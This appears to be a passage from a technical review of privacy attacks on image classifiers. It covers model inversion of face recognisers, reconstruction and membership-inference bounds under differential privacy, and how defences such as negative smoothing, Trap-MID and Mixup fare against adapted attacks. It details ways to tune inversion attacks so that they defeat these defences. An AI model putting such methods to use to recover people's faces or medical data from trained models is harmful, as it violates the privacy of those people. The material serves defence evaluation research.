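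Without a defence, the attack closely reconstructed digits and small colour photographs. It failed against digit classifiers trained with noise, even at large privacy budgets, and the noise barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy. At strict budgets, the attack produced realistic digits that were completely wrong.

Balle and colleagues also proved a limit. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that the attacker would succeed by guessing without the model. If $\delta$ is zero, the chance of success with the model is at most

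$$\kappa\, e^{\epsilon}.$$

If an attacker wants the four digits on a number plate in a training photograph, a random guess succeeds 0.01% of the time, because there are 10,000 combinations. A privacy budget of 1 limits the attacker's success rate to 0.027%, and a budget of 8 limits it to about 30%. The larger budget still rules out reliable reconstruction, but it gives almost no protection against membership inference, where the attacker chooses between only two possibilities.

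Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle used the actual noise in DP-SGD to calculate a tighter limit on reconstruction, and found an attack that nearly reaches it. They gave the attacker all the noisy gradients and a list of ten candidates, one of which was the missing record, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At $\epsilon = 4$, Balle and colleagues' formula would give no limit on the attacker's success. The new limit was about 20% when each training step used 1% of the records, and about 35% when it used nearly all of them. Two models with the same $\epsilon$ can therefore differ substantially in how well they resist reconstruction.

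These results do not restrict an inversion attack on Ana's class. The attacker in the proofs already has her other 29 photographs, so what they reveal about her face counts as prior knowledge and raises $\kappa$ rather than using up the budget. Other published limits assume that the attacker's estimates are correct on average, but the estimates of an attacker with a face generator need not be. Torp and colleagues reached 59% attack accuracy on a model trained without 97.8% of each photograph's pixels, which those limits would treat as perfectly private.

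### Private GANs and private diffusion models

A hospital that wants to release synthetic scans can also add noise during training. In a GAN, only the discriminator trains on real records, so only the discriminator needs DP-SGD. The guarantee then covers the generator and every image it produces, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. In a diffusion model, the same network trains on the real images and generates the synthetic ones.

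In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) compared membership leakage from GANs and diffusion models at the same privacy budgets. They trained the models on handwritten digits and used 20 shadow models to build an attack on each. One GAN used a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update, while the adaptive GAN adjusted that number according to the discriminator's performance. The table shows the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing, and the images' FID, where lower is better.

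| Budget $\epsilon$ | Fixed GAN, AUC | Adaptive GAN, AUC | Diffusion, AUC | Fixed GAN, FID | Adaptive GAN, FID | Diffusion, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | – | 0.75 | 5 | – | 3 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 40 | 19 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 102 | 34 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 183 | 73 | 73 |

Without noise, the GAN and the diffusion model leaked about equally. With a privacy budget of 10, the attack on the GANs was close to guessing, while the diffusion model still leaked a little. Even at a budget of 1, the attack on the diffusion model had a 10-point advantage, well within the 46 points that the guarantee allows. At the two strictest budgets, the adaptive GAN's images were almost as realistic as the diffusion model's, so it offered the better compromise between privacy and realism.

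Sebag and colleagues explain the gap through stability, meaning how much removing one training record can change a model's loss on an image. Diffusion training gives a large weight to removing faint noise from nearly clean images, so small changes in the network can change the loss a lot. Diffusion models also usually train for more steps. However, the proof compares only upper limits on leakage, and a model with a higher limit does not necessarily leak more.

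The experiment is also weaker than it looks in the table. The attack on the diffusion models used a likelihood-ratio test like LiRA, while the attack on the GANs used the discriminator's score, so some of the gap may come from the stronger attack on the diffusion models. The results cover only handwritten digits and don't include the TPR at a very low FPR. The GAN figures may overstate the leakage for a hospital that deletes its discriminator after training.

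### What privacy costs in accuracy

Clipping and noise remove information the model could have learned from, so accuracy falls as the privacy budget gets smaller. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists DP-SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 56.4% at a budget of 1, 73.5% at 4 and 81.4% at 8. The paper's own method reaches 83.0% at a budget of 1, but its guarantee is weaker than DP-SGD's, so the two budgets are not equivalent.

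Differential privacy reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. According to *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), DP-SGD reaches 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes at a privacy budget of 8, after four days of training on 32 high-end GPUs, and the best result at that budget is 39.2%.

Pretraining a network on public images helps a great deal, because the network then has less to learn from the private data. Mokhtari and colleagues report that a network pretrained on ImageNet reaches 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a privacy budget of 1. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 show similar everyday objects, though, and pretraining helps less with medical images. The table gives the AUC for diagnosing disease, as a percentage.

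| Images and model | $\epsilon = 1$ | $\epsilon = 3$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, trained on ImageNet first | 78.5 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Chest X-rays, best published results | 86.3 | – | 89.2 | 93.7 |
| Retina scans, trained on ImageNet first | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| Retina scans, best model without public data | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.7 |

The best private X-ray model at a privacy budget of 1 comes within about seven points of the best non-private one, which may be acceptable for some uses. On retina scans, the networks that Mokhtari and colleagues tested were far below the best published result of 95.1 even without privacy, so the small gaps in those rows do not show that privacy has little effect on performance. Techniques that had raised private accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7%, such as larger batches and averaging over several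 altered copies of each image, gave mixed results on the medical images.

The budgets in the table are also per image, not per patient. The X-ray collection holds 224,316 images of 64,540 patients, about 3.5 each, so a budget of 1 per image becomes about 3.5 for the average patient. Keeping that patient's budget at 1 would require about 0.3 per image, which is stricter than any budget in the table, and patients with many X-rays would need a stricter one still.

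## Why do training defences work, and do they survive an adapted attack?

Researchers who propose training defences often attribute the success of these defences to the model holding less information about the private photographs, which leaves an attacker less to recover. MID and BiDO penalise the network's layers for depending on the input photograph. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* credits MIDRE, which blanks out random patches of the training images, with reducing the private information that the model sees. If this explanation is right, the protection should hold against any attack, whereas a defence that merely disrupts PPA may fail against a different one. Three studies from 2026 tested the defences to find out which is the case, and their results partly conflict.

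### Do the defences remove information?

Torp and colleagues measured HSIC, the dependence measure that BiDO penalises, at the end of each of the four stages of a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. A lower value should mean that a stage passes on less information about the photograph.

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
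| BiDO | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Negative smoothing | 16.0% | 71.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| BiDO, new settings | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |

BiDO slightly raised the dependence it is supposed to lower. TL-DMI, which trains only the last layers on the private photographs, and negative smoothing each cut attack accuracy by about 70 points but left the dependence almost unchanged. Torp and colleagues then looked for BiDO settings that did lower it, reducing the weight on the penalty from 0.05 to 0.001 and dropping the reward for dependence on the label. The penalised dependence fell sharply in the first three stages, but PPA still succeeded 82% of the time.

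This is good evidence against BiDO's own explanation but weaker evidence against the general idea. Nearly all the figures lie between 71 and 74, so the estimate may be close to its maximum and insensitive to real differences. The new settings also left the fourth stage at 71.8, and the classifier uses that stage's features to identify the person.

Another experiment used training photographs with randomly shuffled labels, so that each "person" was a collection of unrelated faces. The network memorised 99.6% of these labels, but its accuracy on new photographs was 0.1%. PPA's reconstructions from this network were much further from the nearest training photograph of the class than those from a normally trained model (a FaceNet distance of 1.25 against 0.77), whereas the network should have been very easy to invert if memorisation caused the leakage.

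A class of unrelated people has no typical face, so an attack that looks for one will fail. The experiment shows that memorising individual photographs is not enough for this kind of inversion to work. The memorising model still isn't private, because the gap attack, which needs only the labels, would be almost 100% accurate against it.

In the hidden-pixel experiment, Torp and colleagues put a layer in front of the network that multiplies each pixel position by its own weight, and added a penalty that pushed most of these weights to zero. In every training photograph, they blanked out the positions whose weights had vanished, then trained a new classifier on what was left. The classifier saw 2.2% of each photograph and still recognised 91.0% of new ones. PPA's attack accuracy was 59.2% on this classifier and 63.4% on the early-stopped undefended model, which was about equally accurate. With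 the stronger attack IF-GMI, the figures were 86.0% and 88.6%. Hiding the pixels therefore gave hardly more protection than the loss of accuracy alone would have.

However, deleting 97.8% of the pixels removes less than 97.8% of the information. Each photograph has 50,176 pixel positions, so about 1,100 remained, as many as in a thumbnail 33 pixels square. Neighbouring pixels in a face are very similar, and the penalty kept the positions that were most useful for recognition. A face generator can fill in the rest. This result counts against the claim that hiding parts of the training images protects people by itself, although MIDRE hides whole patches, such as a mouth, and hides different ones from one training step to the next.

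### Features that people cannot see

Torp and colleagues propose that the defences work by pushing the model towards non-robust features. People cannot see these, so an attacker who recovers them does not recover a recognisable face.

To test this, they measured how easily tiny changes to a photograph make each model give the wrong name. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, searches for such changes up to a chosen size $r$, and the robust accuracy $R_r$ is the share of photographs that the model still labels correctly. Nearly every model scored zero at the usual size of 0.031, about 8 brightness steps out of 255, so the tests used much smaller sizes, all less than one step.

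| Training | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2% | 12.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 12.1% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 0.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 11.9% |

The better a defence resisted PPA, the more fragile the model generally was. Torp and colleagues fitted a formula to 18 models, both undefended and trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI:

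$$\log\frac{A}{1-A} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 R_{0.0025} + \beta_3 R_{0.0005} + \beta_4 R_{0.00001}$$

Here $A$ is the predicted attack accuracy and $T$ is the test accuracy. The predictions were off by about four points on average, but a close fit was to be expected because the formula has five coefficients and was fitted to only eighteen models. The fit also excluded defences that were expected to work by disrupting the attacker's gradients, such as negative smoothing and Trap-MID, which plants a secret trigger for each person. Negative smoothing does break the pattern, with an attack accuracy of 16.0% and a robust accuracy of 76.9% at a size of 0.0005.

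A correlation cannot show that fragile features cause the protection, so Torp and colleagues designed a training method that produces such features on purpose. Where ordinary adversarial training would alter a photograph of Ana until the model mistakes her for Ben and then teach it to answer "Ana" anyway, anti-adversarial training teaches it to answer "Ben":

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{|\delta| \le r} L(\theta, x + \delta, y')\Big]$$

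The first term is the ordinary loss on the photograph $x$ with its true label $y$. In the second term, $\delta$ is an invisible change to the photograph that alters no pixel by more than $r$, and $y'$ is the label of another person chosen at random. The model learns to treat Ana's visible face as background and the invisible pattern as the signal. The ordinary loss is still needed because a model trained only on the invisible patterns would not recognise faces well enough.

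They trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers, five of them chosen at random to get the extra term. PPA's attack accuracy was 84% on the ordinary models and 6.5% on those trained with the term. The main defended model in their comparison recognised 93.9% of new photographs, against 95.8% for an undefended one.

The random assignment shows that the extra term caused the drop, but it doesn't prove that MID or BiDO works in the same way. The evidence for that is still the correlation. The size of the effect also varies. *Confidently Wrong* reports an attack accuracy of 20.7% for anti-adversarial training with the same network and data, but on a DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, the defence lowered attack accuracy only from 65% to 56%.

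Anti-adversarial training makes a model extremely vulnerable to tiny changes in its input images. AutoAttack fooled the model on 88% of photographs with changes of one four-hundredth of a brightness step. Ordinary image files store only whole brightness steps, so an attacker couldn't save such a change. Changes of eight steps can be saved, but at that size the undefended model also scored zero. A developer who has never tried to resist manipulated photographs therefore loses less than the table suggests, but one who relies on adversarial training would have to abandon it to use this defence.

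### Confidence about strangers

*Confidently Wrong* offers a different explanation for why BiDO, MIDRE and negative smoothing work. The researchers showed each model faces of people outside its training data and recorded the score of its top guess. A good model should be unsure about these faces. The average top score was 0.42 for an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with negative smoothing.

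They then trained eight versions of each defence with different settings and similar test accuracy. Within each defence, the versions that were more confident about people outside the training data were harder to invert, and the correlation between this confidence and attack success ranged from −0.91 to −0.96.

PPA starts from generated faces that the target model was not trained on. Suppose an attacker wants to reconstruct Ana's face. In an undefended model, only faces close to hers get a high score for her, so a rising score means the search is getting closer. In an overconfident model, a face unlike hers can score nearly 100%. The score then reaches its maximum early, a problem called premature saturation, so the gradient shrinks and the search stops far from Ana's face.

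To test the link, they used temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $T$ (a temperature, unrelated to the test accuracy above) before computing the scores:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits 5, 2 and 1 by a temperature of $T = 2$ changes the scores from 94%, 5% and 2% to 74%, 16% and 10%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's accuracy does not change. Raising $T$ from 4 to 35 on defended models lowered the average score for strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84% (the paper's introduction gives 24% as the starting figure). Sharpening an undefended model's scores lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

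The experiment shows that overconfidence hinders PPA, but a shrinking gradient does not easily explain the result. PPA's Poincaré loss divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which cancels any division by the temperature $T$. If the researchers kept this loss, as they did in their main tests, the search would follow the same path from a given starting point at every temperature. Softening could then help only in PPA's two selection steps, by letting the attacker choose between faces that would otherwise all score nearly 100%.

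An attacker who has the model's weights can easily soften the scores by dividing the logits by 35, so a defence that depends on overconfidence offers little protection once the attacker knows about it.

Overconfidence also cannot explain every defence. TL-DMI and Trap-MID partly resisted PPA even though their average scores for strangers, 0.48 and 0.35, were close to the undefended model's. Overconfidence may explain little about BiDO too. A later version, BiDO+, also trains on strangers' faces and lowers the average score from 0.60 to 0.22, yet attack accuracy was 52%, against 49% for the original BiDO.

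Training defences can make a door system worse at turning strangers away, modestly with BiDO and MIDRE and severely with negative smoothing. If the developer set the entry score so that the system accepted 95% of employees' photographs, it would also accept 19% of strangers' photographs with an undefended model, 23% with BiDO, 28% with MIDRE and 98% with negative smoothing.

### Changing the attack to fit the defence

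Researchers who study adversarial examples have long tested defences with adaptive attacks, which they adjust to each defence, because many defences had defeated only one particular attack. Most tests of inversion defences still use PPA with its published settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* changed two of these settings and kept the same generator and target models. It raised the learning rate, which sets how far the latent vector moves at each step, from 0.005 to 0.05. It also replaced the Poincaré loss with the ordinary identity loss in one version and a negatively smoothed loss in another.

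The negatively smoothed loss uses the defence's method of setting a target value above 1. With a smoothing factor of −0.05 and the 530 people in FaceScrub, the target is $1 + 0.05 - 0.05/530 = 1.0499$. As in the defence's training, the slope therefore never reaches zero. It settles at about −0.05.

| Target's score | Slope of the identity loss | Slope of the negatively smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
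| 1% | −0.99 | −1.04 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −0.05 |

The two losses behave almost alike early in the search. Once the target's score reaches 99.99%, though, the new loss pushes the target's logit up 500 times as hard as the other loss does, so the search can keep improving a face that the model already classifies as the target.

The table gives attack accuracy on ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, as measured by an ordinary evaluator. The adapted column gives the result for the more successful of the two new versions of PPA, or for the original where neither did better. The last column gives the result for IF-GMI, which also searches inside the generator, run with its published settings.

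| Defence | Test accuracy | PPA | Adapted PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 93.5% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 63.3% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 77.4% |
| Negative smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 8.7% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 38.0% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 38.3% |
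| Anti-adversarial training | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.1% |

Negative smoothing and Trap-MID lost most of their apparent protection under the adapted attack. Trap-MID leaked more than the undefended model did under ordinary PPA. The attack's gain against negative smoothing does not depend on one evaluator. With a robust evaluator, trained to rely on visible features, measured attack success rose from 7% to 48%. The FaceNet distance between the reconstructions and the target's real photographs fell from 1.22 to 0.80, about the same as for ordinary PPA on an undefended model.

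The lasting slope explains only part of this. The slope of the identity loss does fade, yet with that loss the higher learning rate still raised attack accuracy from 10.5% to 46.7% against negative smoothing, and from 40.1% to 85.1% against Trap-MID. The researchers did not test the Poincaré loss at the higher rate, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

Earlier tests show how easily a developer can miss such a weakness. Struppek and colleagues, who proposed negative smoothing, had tried a higher learning rate and the identity loss, but never together. The Trap-MID paper had tested attackers who knew about the triggers, and the MIDRE paper had tested an attacker who knew which parts of the images the defence erased.

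The two changes do not strengthen every attack. They raised IF-GMI's attack accuracy against negative smoothing from 9% to 53%, but weakened it against most other models, including the undefended one. On CelebA, adapted PPA did little better than the ordinary version against a negatively smoothed ResNet-152 (36% compared with 34%). An attacker has no evaluator to show which version worked best, though the negatively smoothed loss was the better choice for most defences. A developer should run several attacks and judge the defence by the most successful one.

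TL-DMI kept some protection against all of these attacks. The highest success rate against it was 46%, compared with about 97% against the undefended model. TL-DMI's lower test accuracy explains only part of that gap. In the tests by Torp and colleagues, IF-GMI succeeded 42% of the time against TL-DMI and 89% against an early-stopped model with about the same test accuracy. These figures come from ordinary evaluators, however, and Gemini's verdicts had earlier shown almost no benefit from TL-DMI.

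Anti-adversarial training was hardly affected, and the robust evaluator also gave a low figure, 4%. This fits the idea that the model holds little visible facial detail to leak, but it isn't conclusive because neither change was designed to defeat this defence. The model's gradients point almost entirely off the manifold of realistic images, so an attacker might do better by averaging gradients over many altered copies of a face, as Peng and colleagues did with other models.

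### How far the robustness tradeoff extends

If fragile features protect privacy in general, the formula that Torp and colleagues fitted should also predict leakage from the models they left out. At first it did not. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* applied the published coefficients to 32 such models, including models trained with Trap-MID, negative smoothing and adversarial training, and found a typical error of 34 points, compared with 5 on the original models.

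They suspected that the measurements of leakage were wrong. They refitted the formula to 16 models of the original kinds and predicted the other 32 again. The typical error fell from 28 points with ordinary PPA and an ordinary evaluator to 16 points with the adapted attacks and the robust evaluator. Models that had seemed to escape the tradeoff mostly moved towards it once their leakage was measured with a better attack.

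An error of 16 points is still large, and the coefficients changed considerably between the two studies. In the original formula, test accuracy made almost no difference once robust accuracy was known, but in the new formula for the adapted attacks and an ordinary evaluator, it had the largest coefficient. The coefficient for the smallest changes, of size 0.00001, went from positive to negative. Robust accuracy at 0.0025 had a positive coefficient every time, so the general direction of the relationship between privacy and robustness is better supported than its exact size. The same laboratory ran both studies and reused many of the same trained models, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

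The researchers explain the tradeoff using the geometry described by Peng and colleagues, in which the generator keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface of realistic images. Robust models respond to eyes, noses and jawlines, so more of their gradient should lie along that surface. The results for adversarial training fit this explanation, with an alignment score of 0.42 compared with 0.14 for the undefended model. For the other defences, alignment was a poor guide to leakage. Negative smoothing scored 0.22, more than the undefended model, yet ordinary PPA had failed against it. Trap-MID scored only 0.01, yet the adapted attack succeeded against it 87% of the time.

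### The dispute over Mixup

Mixup is a common training technique that blends two photographs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_i + (1-m)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y_i + (1-m)\,y_j$$

If $m$ is 0.7, the model is trained on a picture that is 70% Ana and 30% Ben, and the correct output is 70% Ana and 30% Ben. Developers use this blending to make classifiers more accurate and better calibrated. *Confidently Wrong* recommends it as a defence against inversion. On FaceScrub, the attack's accuracy against it was 10.9%, lower than against any of the seven defences in the comparison. The model was also less confident about strangers than an undefended one, with an average top score of 0.27. Positive label smoothing, which softens the labels without blending photographs, gave no protection, so the protection appears to come from the blending.

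In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Mixup looks like a poor defence. Ordinary PPA succeeded 48.8% of the time and the adapted attack 90.6%. The two studies' results differ by 38 points even with the unadapted attack, so adaptation cannot fully explain the difference.

They used very different strengths of Mixup. Training draws $m$ at random from a distribution set by the strength $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, most draws are close to 0 or 1, and the fainter photograph makes up less than a tenth of the picture in about half the blends. At $\alpha = 2.5$, most draws are near one half, and the fainter photograph makes up less than a tenth in only 3% of blends. The table compares the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

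| | Stronger Mixup | Weaker Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Strength $\alpha$ | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Average share of the fainter photograph | 33% | 16% |
| Test accuracy, undefended | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| Test accuracy, Mixup | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| Ordinary PPA, undefended | 85.9% | 82.3% |
| Ordinary PPA, Mixup | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Ordinary IF-GMI, Mixup | Not tested | 76.1% |
| Adapted PPA, Mixup | Not tested | 90.6% |

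The weaker setting made the classifier more accurate, while the stronger one lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. The pattern was the same on CelebA. The stronger Mixup lowered test accuracy by 4 points and reduced the success rate of ordinary PPA from 73% to 19%. The weaker one raised test accuracy by 5 points and reduced PPA's success rate from 46% to 26%, but the adapted attack raised it to 67%.

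The difference in strength probably explains much of the disagreement under ordinary PPA, but it may not explain all of it, because the two undefended models also differ by two points in test accuracy, which suggests that their training differed in other ways. Neither study trained models at both strengths under the same conditions.

The more important gap is that the stronger Mixup has not been tested against an adapted attack. The paper that recommends it used PPA and PPDG, which also fine-tunes the generator, both with the default Poincaré loss. Mixup made the search's gradients smaller and left the faces it produced further from the target. These results suggest that the search was struggling, and a new loss and a higher learning rate were enough to overcome much the same difficulty in the weaker version.

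They also argue that Mixup escapes the robustness tradeoff. At a change of 0.0005, it lowered robust accuracy by 9 points, whereas anti-adversarial training lowered it by 85 points and gave less protection against PPA. This would be an important exception if the protection is real. The later formula for the adapted attack gives a rough forecast. With the stronger Mixup's test accuracy of 94.6% and its robust accuracies of 0%, 75.6% and 92.3%, the right-hand side is

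$$-7.30 + 11.01 \times 0.946 + 2.74 \times 0 + 1.13 \times 0.756 - 2.60 \times 0.923 \approx 1.57,$$

which corresponds to an attack accuracy of about 83%. The same calculation for that study's undefended model gives 88%. The formula's typical error on models outside the fit was 20 points, and it knows nothing about how blending changes what a network learns about a face. Strong Mixup may hide less than the weak version did and remove more. An adapted attack on the model with $\alpha = 2.5$ would show which, and the 10.9% describes only its resistance to PPA with the published settings.
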